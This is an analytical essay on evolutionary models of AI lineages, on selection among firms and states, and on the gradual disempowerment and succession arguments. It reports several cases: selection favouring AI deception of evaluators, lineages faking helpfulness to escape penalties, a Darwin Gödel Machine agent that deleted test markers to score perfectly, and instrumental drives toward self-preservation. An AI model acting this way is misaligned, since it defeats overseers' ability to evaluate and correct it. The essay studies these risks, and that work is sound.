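Models of biological evolution usually assume that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. But an AI system that designs its successor might produce something very different from itself, and later generations would probably never return to the old design. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as a tree that only branches forward. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. The tree is infinite because the supply of possible programs is practically inexhaustible. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has more than two trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or do nothing.

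The fitness $f_n$ of program $n$ is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. The design probability $Q_{mn}$ is the chance that program $n$, if it produces a successor at all, produces program $m$. People choose the fitness values but not the design probabilities, which follow from the programs' own code. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, the next generation is

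$$y_m(t+1)=\sum_n Q_{mn}\,f_n\,y_n(t).$$

Average fitness need not rise in this model. Fisher's theorem doesn't apply, because successors may be completely different from their parents. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, each successor receives less computing power than its parent, and fitness sinks towards zero. Selection can't stop the decline because there are no alternative successors.

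The fittest type can lose even when there are plenty of alternatives. Biologists call one version of this the survival of the flattest. A design that works only if every detail is right sits on a high, narrow peak of fitness, and mutations move most of its offspring off the peak. Suppose mutations affect two traits and a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide. By the formula Harris gives, the population's growth factor is then only 38% of its best members' fitness. A population on a peak half as high but ten times as wide does better, with a growth factor equal to 45% of the narrow peak's height. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

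In the long run, what matters is how well a program's descendants do. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants grows per generation:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

where $Z_n(s)$ is the total size of the line after $s$ generations. For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. A's line is twice as large after one generation. B's line overtakes it in the third, and after ten generations it is 19 times as large. Someone who picked A because it performed better would have picked the worse lineage, and no test of A and B alone could have revealed the mistake.

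### Locked copies

Harris shows that fitness does reach its maximum if the model also assumes an upper limit on fitness and a condition he calls η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, which designs only further copies and keeps the same fitness forever. Every good design then leaves a line that keeps growing at its original rate. Lines with lower fitness shrink as a share of the population until nearly all programs are close to the highest fitness that the tree allows.

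Locked copies can take a long time to spread. If copies with a fitness of 2 start out as one in a million among programs with a fitness of 1.9, they need about 270 generations to become equally common. Under the weaker assumption that each program has only a chance η of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can keep rising and falling indefinitely. Harris can then guarantee only that its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum, or a twentieth of the maximum if η is 5%.

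AI companies do something like locking when they keep the weights of old models. But a stored file doesn't grow, and a frozen model's fitness doesn't stay constant. A model that was worth running in 2024 may not be worth running two years later, because better ones have become available. Harris's model leaves out this competition, since each program has a fixed fitness that doesn't depend on which other programs exist.

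Maximum fitness is also good for people only if they give computing power to the programs that serve them best. Harris proves that if expected usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and can't fall below some floor, expected usefulness will settle at the level that corresponds to maximum fitness. Without a floor, the guarantee fails, because a single rogue program could cause a catastrophe while nearly all the others were fine. And if fitness has no upper limit, useless programs can repeatedly become a large fraction of the population even with locking, because one new design may be so successful that its defective offspring outnumber all earlier programs.

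### Selection for ability and deception

Harris then splits fitness into two parts. A program earns some computing power through real capability and some by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

$$f=f_C+f_D.$$

He assumes that the two traits vary independently, so a program with any level of capability could have any level of deceptiveness. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts of fitness then reach their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 2, the fittest possible program has a fitness of 12, and an honest program that is equally capable has 10. Selection favours the deceptive one even though capability can contribute five times as much. Multiplying the two parts instead of adding them would have the same outcome, as long as the traits vary independently.

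The result depends more on that independence. If designers, human or artificial, had to divide a fixed effort between the two traits, and effort spent on capability always brought a greater advantage, selection would favour capability alone. The theorem also doesn't show that deception is advantageous. If companies catch and retrain enough deceptive models, as Boudry expects, honesty will be the most advantageous. Harris has shown that if some form of deception gives even a slight advantage, selection will favour it and increase it beyond a moderate amount.

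As a remedy, he suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the test, but they would gain nothing by misleading a person. This would have prevented the kind of mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o's flattering update. However, much of what people want from AI, such as sound advice on a divorce, has no objective test, and a company that selected only for what it could score automatically would neglect it.

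Harris acknowledges that his programs can't communicate, form coalitions or change their designs in response to what people do. They also can't borrow one another's code, as real AI lineages often do.

### Helpfulness as insurance

Harris assumes that people control computing power throughout. Butler guessed that machines dependent on people would evolve to help them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao ask whether AI systems would still do so as people's control over computing power weakens.

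Lo and Zhao's model uses AI generations as its unit of time, each a cycle of training and deployment that lasts between three months and a year. In each generation, a helpful AI instance spends some of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies of itself. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour "aligned", but they use the term only for what an instance does, regardless of its goals. The inherited trait is the share of a lineage's behaviour that is helpful.

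Selection favours helpful AI systems only if people direct resources to the particular systems that helped them, which Lo and Zhao call targeting. Dependence on people isn't enough by itself. If AI systems make people healthier and richer, people can build more data centres, but those data centres will run selfish lineages as readily as helpful ones. The helpful lineage has then used its own resources to produce a benefit that its rivals share without contributing.

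Ordinary payment is one way to do this. Let $s$ be the chance that people reward a helpful instance and $1-s$ the chance that they reward a self-directed one by mistake. Let $B$ be the size of the reward and $c$ the cost of helping, both as fractions of what an instance normally earns. Selection favours complete helpfulness if

$$(2s-1)B\geq c.$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with accuracy in place of relatedness. The reward must be at least 1.25 times the cost if people are right 90% of the time, and at least five times the cost if they are right 60% of the time.

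Lo and Zhao's main result is that some helpfulness can evolve even if people give AI systems less in return than the systems give up by helping. All the instances of an AI lineage share weights and often data centres, so one security flaw or power failure can disable them all. If people then restore the systems that have helped them, helpfulness protects the lineage from extinction.

A simplified example with invented numbers, not Lo and Zhao's, shows how this works. A shock comes in 10% of periods. In a normal period, a self-directed instance leaves three copies and a helpful one leaves two. After a shock, people restore only the helpful instances, so these again leave two copies each and the self-directed ones leave none. If a share $q$ of a lineage's behaviour is helpful, its size is multiplied by $3-q$ in a normal period and by $2q$ in a shock. The table shows lineages that start with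 the equivalent of one instance and go through nine normal periods and one shock.

| Helpful share | Growth in a normal period | Growth in a shock | Size after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2,901 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4,575 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3,815 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1,024 |

Self-directed instances leave more copies on average, 2.7 to the helpful instances' 2.0, but a lineage with no other kind dies out in the first shock. Because growth multiplies from one period to the next, the most successful lineage is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth,

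$$0.9\ln(3-q)+0.1\ln(2q).$$

Its slope is $-0.9/(3-q)+0.1/q$, which is zero when $q=0.3$. Long-run growth therefore peaks when 30% of behaviour is helpful.

Helpfulness loses value as insurance if people also restore self-directed instances after a shock. At 0.25 copies per self-directed instance, the best helpful share falls to 17%. At 0.5 copies or more, selection favours no helpfulness, even though people still treat helpful instances four times as well.

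The calculation also assumes that a lineage's instances act separately, so that some are always helping when a shock arrives. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite case, in which all instances do the same thing in each period. The lineage then can't spread its risk, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the example, restoring self-directed instances at just over 0.05 copies would be enough to eliminate helpfulness. Copies of one model running on similar instructions may well behave alike, so the 0.5 limit is probably too high.

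### Conditions on targeting and dependence

In Lo and Zhao's full model, if people give no rewards in normal times, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

$$\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1}-(1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

cut off at zero and one. Here $p$ is the chance of a shock, $h_H$ is the number of copies that human restoration provides, and $h_A$ is the number that the lineage can restore by itself. The fraction $p/c$ is the value of helpfulness as insurance. The term with $1-s$ subtracts the effect of people restoring self-directed instances by mistake, and the term with $h_A/h_H$ subtracts the effect of the lineage's ability to rescue itself.

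If the chance of a shock is 2% and helping carries a 10% penalty, at most 20% of behaviour can be helpful, even if people target their help perfectly. That maximum falls to 8% if their targeting is 90% accurate, and to zero if it is about 86% accurate or less, even when the lineage can't restore itself at all. If the lineage can provide a fifth as much restoration as people do, the maximum is zero even with perfect targeting.

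Both conditions could weaken over time. A lineage might put resources into its own backups. In the worked example, a helpful lineage gains two copies after a shock for each copy it gives up in a normal period. If giving up a copy to maintain private backups gained it more than two, selection would abruptly stop favouring helpfulness. The lineage would still give up copies for protection against shocks, but that protection would no longer come from people.

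Growth in the number of AI instances could have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, doubling the AI population halves the help people can give each one. Helpfulness then disappears for good if the AI population can keep growing without this help. If it can't, shocks sometimes shrink the population enough for helpfulness to return.

People might also stop targeting. Checking which systems really help takes effort, and even people who don't check may benefit from the better behaviour that results. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who don't, treat the difference as heritable, and let both types reproduce. If everyone benefits equally, the checkers have fewer descendants and eventually vanish. Checkers can spread only if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and there are enough of them at the start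 to influence how AI behaves. Tying checking to reproduction is the least convincing part of the model. Governments pay for food inspection out of taxes, so it continues regardless of how many children inspectors have. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result.

### Why some helpfulness may not be enough

Selection favours the amount of helpfulness that best protects the lineage, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, the share of helpful behaviour that people need is

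$$\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_++\beta_-},$$

where $\beta_+$ is the benefit from a unit of helpful activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equally strong, people need more than half of AI behaviour to be helpful. The 30% in the worked example would be enough only if helpful activity did more than 2.3 times as much good as self-directed activity did harm.

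If AI falls short of this level, the outcome depends on whether it can survive without people. An AI population that can't recover on its own harms the people it needs to restore it. As the human population declines, shocks hit AI harder, the AI population shrinks, and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that under their assumptions such an AI population never drives humanity to extinction. An AI population that can grow fast enough unaided isn't held back in this way. As people decline, their help also becomes less valuable to AI, so AI becomes even less helpful.

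Chance can determine whether AI becomes as helpful as people need it to be. Lo and Zhao simulated AI that could partly restore itself and was at first less helpful than people needed. They show two runs with identical settings but different shocks. In one, five shocks during the first human generation slowed the growth of AI. This gave the human population time to grow, which made people more useful as rescuers, and AI helpfulness rose past the required level. In the other run, there was only one shock, AI expanded faster, and the human population declined towards zero. Helpfulness passed the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

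These simulations assume that self-directed AI harms people, so they can't be evidence that it would. A program that used all its resources to copy itself might use a trivial amount of electricity, or it might compete with people for land and power. The model treats the size of that harm as a free parameter, which determines how much helpfulness people need from AI.

### How harsh human control should be

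As long as people decide which systems run, they can also penalise self-directed ones directly. The domestication debate is partly about whether such control works, and Lo and Zhao add that its severity matters. In their example, real helpfulness reduces a lineage's growth by 10% and faking it reduces growth by 15%. Human judges misclassify 10% of the systems that aren't faking. The table shows each type's growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed lineage.

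| Penalty for seeming self-directed | Self-directed | Really helpful | Faking helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 |

Real helpfulness does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A 10% penalty is too mild to make helping worthwhile, while a 90% penalty makes false accusations so damaging that faking beats real helpfulness, because fakers always fool the evaluator in this model. Halving the error rate to 5% would remove the 56% upper limit, so in this example better evaluation does more good than harsher punishment.

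People may also lose the means to impose penalties. Staying able to work without AI takes effort, and that effort is useful only when AI fails. Lo and Zhao find that as AI becomes more reliable, selection among people preserves less of this independence, and people lose some of their power to restrict AI.

If control ends, the helpfulness it produced may last for a while. When people treat all systems alike and helping lowers fitness by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its former value in 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. With well-targeted restoration, the change can be much slower. In three such simulated cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, although it eventually settled between 20% and 48%. Good behaviour soon after people relax their control would therefore be weak evidence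 that it will last.

### How fast AI could adapt

The other model, in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, concerns the speed of such changes. In Lo and Zhao's very simple setting, each individual chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. A lineage does best in the long run if its members choose each action as often as it succeeds. If action A succeeds in 60% of generations, the best lineage chooses A 60% of the time. A lineage that always chose A would grow quickly, but would die out the first time A failed.

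Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation by the long-run growth that a lineage loses through choosing A with the wrong frequency. If A succeeds with probability $p$ and the lineage chooses it with frequency $b$, the loss per generation is

$$R_p(b)=p\ln\frac{p}{b}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}.$$

In the numerical example, A used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest still choose A 40% of the time. Their loss is 0.081, which means they grow about 8% more slowly per generation than the adapted lineage.

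The population can adapt in three ways. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed and the adapted lineage gradually outgrows the maladapted one. In Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

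| Growth loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 generations | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 generations | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. With an advantage of 0.081 per generation, it needs about 114 generations just to become as common as the maladapted lineage. Learning avoids this delay because the maladapted lineage can adapt without being replaced.

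This ranking holds only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closes only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reduce the loss to 1%, while Darwinian evolution takes 145. Trying more variants also brings diminishing returns because no single variant can close more than half the gap. Going from one variant to five saves about two generations, but going from five to twenty saves less than half a generation. If each variant uses resources, an agent trying to limit its resource use should stop at a moderate number, and on a hard enough problem it shouldn't search at all.

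Agent-directed evolution outperforms Lamarckian evolution partly because it is defined to include the same learning plus a search that never produces a worse result. Real searches do produce worse results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's often did. The figures in the table show how large the advantage could be if every attempt helped at least a little, so they overstate the benefit of real self-improvement by an unknown amount.

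### Searching towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator is wrong about which behaviour is best. The agent's variants and its learning now move towards the evaluator's target. The error measured against that target shrinks towards zero exactly as fast as before, but the true loss settles at its value for the wrong target. Generating more variants only gets the agent there sooner.

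The damage from a faulty evaluator depends on its target. In Lo and Zhao's example, the lineage starts at 40% and should move to 60%. If the evaluator's target is 50%, the lineage ends up with a quarter of its original loss, so the faulty evaluator still helps. The final loss is 2.4 times the original if the target is 30%, and 3.8 times if it is 90%. On the way to 90%, the lineage passes close to 60%, but more search shortens the time it spends there, while the evaluator's scores keep improving. Search towards a wrong target increases the loss only if the target is worse than the starting behaviour, but more search never corrects the error.

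Lo and Zhao report a real case involving the Darwin Gödel Machine. One of its agents was tested for hallucinated tool use, which means claiming to have used a tool when it hasn't. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect the problem. Harris's proposal to replace human judgment with automated tests faces the same risk, because an agent can defeat such a test without deceiving anyone.

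In Lo and Zhao's model, the population as a whole eventually recovers, because the lineage with the right behaviour is there from the start and outgrows the misguided one. Recovery can take much longer when the target is only slightly wrong. The right lineage needs about 450 generations to catch up if the target is 50% and more than 40,000 if it is 59%, though in that case the loss in the meantime is tiny.

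This recovery does not necessarily benefit people, because the model defines the "right" behaviour as whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, whether or not people want it. If flattery helped AI assistants spread, natural selection would push the population towards flattery even when an evaluator correctly penalised it. Selection would be an independent check on faulty evaluators only where the systems people run most are also the ones that serve them best.

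### What the models have not been tested against

None of the three papers tests its model against data from real AI lineages. Harris's paper consists of theorems and constructed examples. Lo and Zhao's simulations use the equations of their model, so they can show what its assumptions imply but not whether they are true. Testing the insurance model would require records of how often failures disable a whole lineage, which systems people restore afterwards, and whether those systems had really been more helpful. Lo and Zhao say they have no series of events that match their definition of a shock.

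Lo and Zhao tested how much their conclusion depends on the numbers they chose. They drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with shocks in 0.1% to 5% of AI generations and helping costs of 2% to 50%. They assumed that AI couldn't restore itself at all, which favours helpfulness. Selection produced as much helpfulness as people needed in only 2.4% of the combinations. This rose to 99.7% when they simultaneously made shocks more frequent, reduced the cost of helping, made targeting more accurate and lowered the required share. They warn that neither figure is the probability of a real-world outcome.

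In the same exercise, the figure rose from 2.4% to 36% when people also rewarded systems in normal times, with a bonus worth 20% of what an instance ordinarily earns. All the other ranges stayed the same. If the model is roughly right, what people reward day to day could influence AI's evolution far more than which systems they rescue after a disaster.

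## How AI changes selection among firms and states

The people who choose among AI systems also compete with one another through their firms and states. If the pressure claim is right about these institutions, AI affects which of them grow and survive. How much of this change is selection depends on how ways of using AI spread between institutions.

### Growth, imitation and decision

Suppose a few firms let an AI agent sign contracts with suppliers without a manager's approval. The practice could become common through selection if those firms grow faster or last longer than the others, even if no other firm adopts it. It could also spread by imitation, if other firms see these ones doing well and copy them, or by decision, if a parent company orders it for every subsidiary or a government requires it of contractors. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of scenarios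 in which AI gradually displaces people, gives an example of decision. British railway companies fought over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled the matter in the Gauge Act of 1846.

The economist Alchian (1950) gave the classic account of selection among firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He wanted to explain which firms survive without assuming that managers know how to maximise profits. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. If the petrol were on a different road, different travellers would get through, so the pattern of traffic would change without any driver changing course.

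Alchian concluded that questionnaires are a poor way to study such changes. If wages rise, every businessman may truthfully say that he has not cut his workforce. But firms that already employed few people per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm comes to employ fewer people per machine. Managers could likewise all report that AI hasn't changed their hiring while the economy shifts towards firms that never hired many people.

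Alchian thought real managers imitate rather than behave at random. Because they are uncertain what works, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard markup or advertising policy. Some copy badly and stumble on something better. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

Copying successful firms may not help, because their success may be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A manager would learn nothing by studying the winners' technique, and may be making the same mistake by copying the AI policy of an industry's three fastest-growing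 firms.

Alchian also stressed that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, however poorly they all perform. If every firm still required a manager to sign its contracts, none would lose customers because of the requirement, even if the managers were slow. Firms come under pressure to drop the requirement when rivals have dropped it or seem about to.

### How slowly growth alone works

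Selection among firms can be very slow. Suppose firms that delegate important decisions to AI produce 10% of an industry's output and grow by 8% a year, while the others grow by 5%. After $t$ years, the delegating firms' share is

$$s(t)=\frac{0.1\times1.08^t}{0.1\times1.08^t+0.9\times1.05^t}.$$

The delegating firms' share is only 16% after 20 years and takes about 78 years to reach half. To reach half in ten years, these firms would have to grow by about 31% a year.

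Imitation changes the result completely. The table adds the assumption that each year, firms accounting for 5% of the remaining output switch to delegation.

| How delegation spreads | Share after 20 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth only | 16% | 78 years |
| Imitation only, with equal growth | 68% | 11 years |
| Both | 75% | 10 years |

In the first year of the combined case, faster growth adds 0.3 percentage points to the share and imitation adds 4.5. In the Price equation, faster growth belongs to the selection term and imitation to the transmission term. If AI transforms an industry within a decade, most of the change will probably come from firms that switched by imitating others, unless the difference in growth is very large.

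The growth gap may still influence managers, who may switch to delegating when they see that delegating firms grow faster. But managers can also switch because of a rumour or a consultant's presentation. Imitation can therefore quickly spread a practice that managers wrongly believe is profitable, although their belief can't make the firms that adopt it grow.

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations change much less than this example assumes. They thought that investments in equipment and specialised staff, internal politics and precedent make existing organisations hard to change, so new kinds of organisation mostly have to replace old ones. How well this applies to AI depends on the use. Any firm can buy its staff a chatbot subscription within a week. Reorganising a hospital so that an AI system allocates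 beds and operating theatres is far harder, and hospitals founded with such a system might replace older ones before those managed to copy them.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter combined the two processes in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, a firm's routines, its regular ways of doing things, play the part of genes. Firms with profitable routines expand, and firms with unprofitable ones look for better routines, often by copying. The combined row of the table is a very crude version of this idea.

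### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose criticised this approach in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She called it "downright obscurantism" to describe a firm's growth as the unfolding of its genetic nature, and she found innovation easier to understand as a deliberate act than as a chance mutation. She also argued that Alchian's account of competition depended on the human motives he had tried to leave out. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed, whereas new firms appear because people hope to make money.

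Penrose added that people who run firms may try to change their environment instead of adapting to it. An AI company that lobbies against a safety law is trying to change which firms profit. A forecast that treats the law as fixed, as a biologist might treat the climate, would leave out the company's influence on it.

Penrose also had political reasons to be cautious about biological analogies, according to Levallois (2011), *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*. She suspected them of a conservative bias, as in social Darwinism, and Levallois connects this suspicion with her life, including her defence of the scholar Owen Lattimore against McCarthyism. The suspicion is still relevant, because saying that evolution favours firms without workers can easily sound like saying that nobody could or should do anything about it.

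The arithmetic of the growth example works whatever the managers' motives are, but her objection limits what anyone can predict from it, because managers, voters and legislators who see where a trend is heading can alter the growth rates. Winter added that if no one knows why a firm is profitable, its rivals can't tell which of its habits to copy. He also pointed out that selection is weak where competition is weak. The only hospital in a region, for example, could ignore AI for years without closing.

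### Competition among states

States fit the evolutionary scheme less well than firms. There are only about 200 of them, they rarely split into new ones, and since 1945 conquest has hardly ever eliminated one. Competition can still influence how they use technology. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition narrows the ways a society can combine its technology with its institutions. He thought the scale of analysis was crucial. A historian studying one ministry over five years will find people making choices, while one comparing many states over centuries may find that most ended up with similar weapons and industries.

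Japan illustrates both views. Its rulers were able to restrict foreign contact for more than two centuries because no strong power forced them to stop. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a conscript army, railways and a modern navy. Japanese leaders, including those who overthrew the old government in 1868, adopted the new technology because they feared what would happen if they didn't. No foreign power had conquered Japan and replaced its institutions.

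Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. Leaders choose these changes under the threat of selection. That threat can be effective even if no state ever disappears, so the survival of existing states is not evidence that competition is weak.

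But leaders can respond to a threat in more than one way. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Many more could have built them but didn't, because alliances and treaties offered them some security without the weapons. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new military technology to an open door that people may or may not go through. Military AI will probably be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, because much of it is software that has civilian uses and that inspectors can't count. Even so, competition leaves states some choice about which AI to adopt and how much authority to give it.

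### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition of this kind could cause people to lose their influence over their own institutions, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states currently serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. Institutions also serve people because they need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important protection, though it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse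 an order. The need for educated workers and motivated armies gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

If AI replaces people in these roles, the protection weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or similar sources. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position and also have automated police.

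Kulveit and colleagues then explain why institutions would replace people despite these dangers. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would make decisions more slowly than its rivals. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system requires only computing power. Employers of people must also meet minimum wage, safety and social security requirements, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Expecting automation can help bring it about, because people and firms stop investing in skills they think will soon be worthless. Governments face similar pressures from military rivals, and officials may prefer AI because it doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

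They add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Failures in one institution can then spread to others, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence politicians and public attitudes for decades. Even a remedy could shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people would have money again, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

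Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy and have little say in government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The argument for relative disempowerment requires only that AI takes over most economic and political decisions. Absolute disempowerment also requires that people's remaining income and property are too little to buy food and shelter.

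### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Institutions have sometimes mistreated the people they depended on. Slave plantations depended entirely on enslaved workers and treated them with extreme cruelty. Early textile mills also depended on their workers, but it took legislation to limit children's working hours. An institution's dependence on people protects them when they can withhold what it needs. Plantation owners used violence to stop enslaved people from withholding their labor. This refines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues but does not refute it, because workers whom AI can replace have nothing useful to withhold.

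Lo and Zhao's point that dependence on people doesn't by itself favour helping them applies to firms as well as to AI systems. A firm that paid for a public clinic would improve the health of its rivals' workers as well as its own. A state keeps more of the benefit from what it spends on its citizens, because most children who attend its schools will later work and pay taxes there. Dependence on people should therefore give states a stronger reason than firms to serve them, and its loss would matter most in government.

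Some people already have influence without supplying labour. Retired people pay less tax than they did when they worked and no employer needs them, but democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and medical care. They have votes, savings and working relatives who expect to grow old. Norway also complicates the comparison with rentier states, since it discovered large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy. Neither example settles the question, because the retired live among working people who share their interests, and Norway was already a democracy that still needed its citizens for everything except oil. But both suggest that laws and habits formed while a state depends on its people can outlast some of that dependence.

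The economic part of the argument also depends on who owns the AI. If most people owned shares in AI companies, they could receive income without working, as landlords can, so falling wages would not necessarily leave them poor or powerless as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership or redistribution could keep people prosperous, but they expect people's share of economic decisions to fall anyway. That expectation is more plausible if ownership is concentrated or if owners leave all the decisions to AI.

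Jedlička objects that the people in this scenario are too passive. He says that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse, and give little attention to conflict and organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. Predictions of disempowerment could also prevent it by alarming people into action. Jedlička compares such effects to a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail makes it fail, although here the belief would make the predicted outcome less likely.

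The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that governments with AI surveillance could stop unrest before it mattered. The historical examples also partly support their argument. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machinery, whereas screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed scripts. If resistance works mainly while institutions need the people resisting, it has to come before that need ends.

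Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. He expects the European Union's labour protections and China's tight political control to produce different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is global and permanent. A country that kept people in more of its important roles would test whether doing so is a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that such a country would fall behind and come under pressure to change. But if the disadvantage amounted to three percentage points of growth a year, it would take decades to become decisive, and the country might decide to accept it.

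### Estep's succession thesis

Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on what happens when institutions need people less. Estep starts with the people who control the most powerful AI systems and asks what those people do for the systems.

He builds on an older argument, instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. According to this argument, an AI system with almost any fixed goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, prevent changes to its goal, improve itself and gather resources. Estep replies that today's language models have no such fixed goal. They handle millions of users' goals at once, and he compares such a system to a river, whose water is always changing.

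But the companies already do most of these things for their models, for commercial reasons. They guard them against attack and theft, try to stop competitors from making cheap imitations, work constantly to improve them, and raise vast sums for chips and electricity. Estep's succession thesis is that as companies delegate more of this work to AI, the tendency to protect and strengthen the system will gradually move from the people to the AI. He compares the process to a self-driving program that learns from everything a car's driver does and takes over a little more at a time until the steering wheel no longer works.

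His main evidence is that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work. This is a large change in who writes the code, but only indirect evidence about who decides what the code should achieve. Better evidence for the thesis would be records showing that AI systems increasingly set research priorities, allocate computing power or approve their own security rules, and that people seldom overrule them.

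Protection by an owner also doesn't usually turn into self-protection. Farmers have cleared forests, dug canals and fought pests to grow wheat for thousands of years, but this hasn't made wheat able to plan for its own survival. AI systems differ from wheat because they can learn from their owners' behaviour, so the transfer Estep proposes is at least possible. However, companies protect their business rather than any particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o despite protests from users, and a system that learned from this example might learn that companies replace old models when better ones are ready.

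Estep is more persuasive about the later stages. If an AI system runs critical infrastructure and most of a company's research, its controllers may not want to switch it off even when they have doubts about it. The system needn't resist or want to survive, because their dependence on it would be enough to keep it running. This danger complements the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because institutions that rely more on AI and less on people will find it easier to ignore people as well as harder to refuse AI.

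He concludes that governments should regulate the incentives of AI companies and states as well as the behaviour of AI systems. That conclusion holds even if AI systems never acquire the dispositions he expects, because the companies themselves are already visibly seeking resources and protection.

### Adoption, profits and survival

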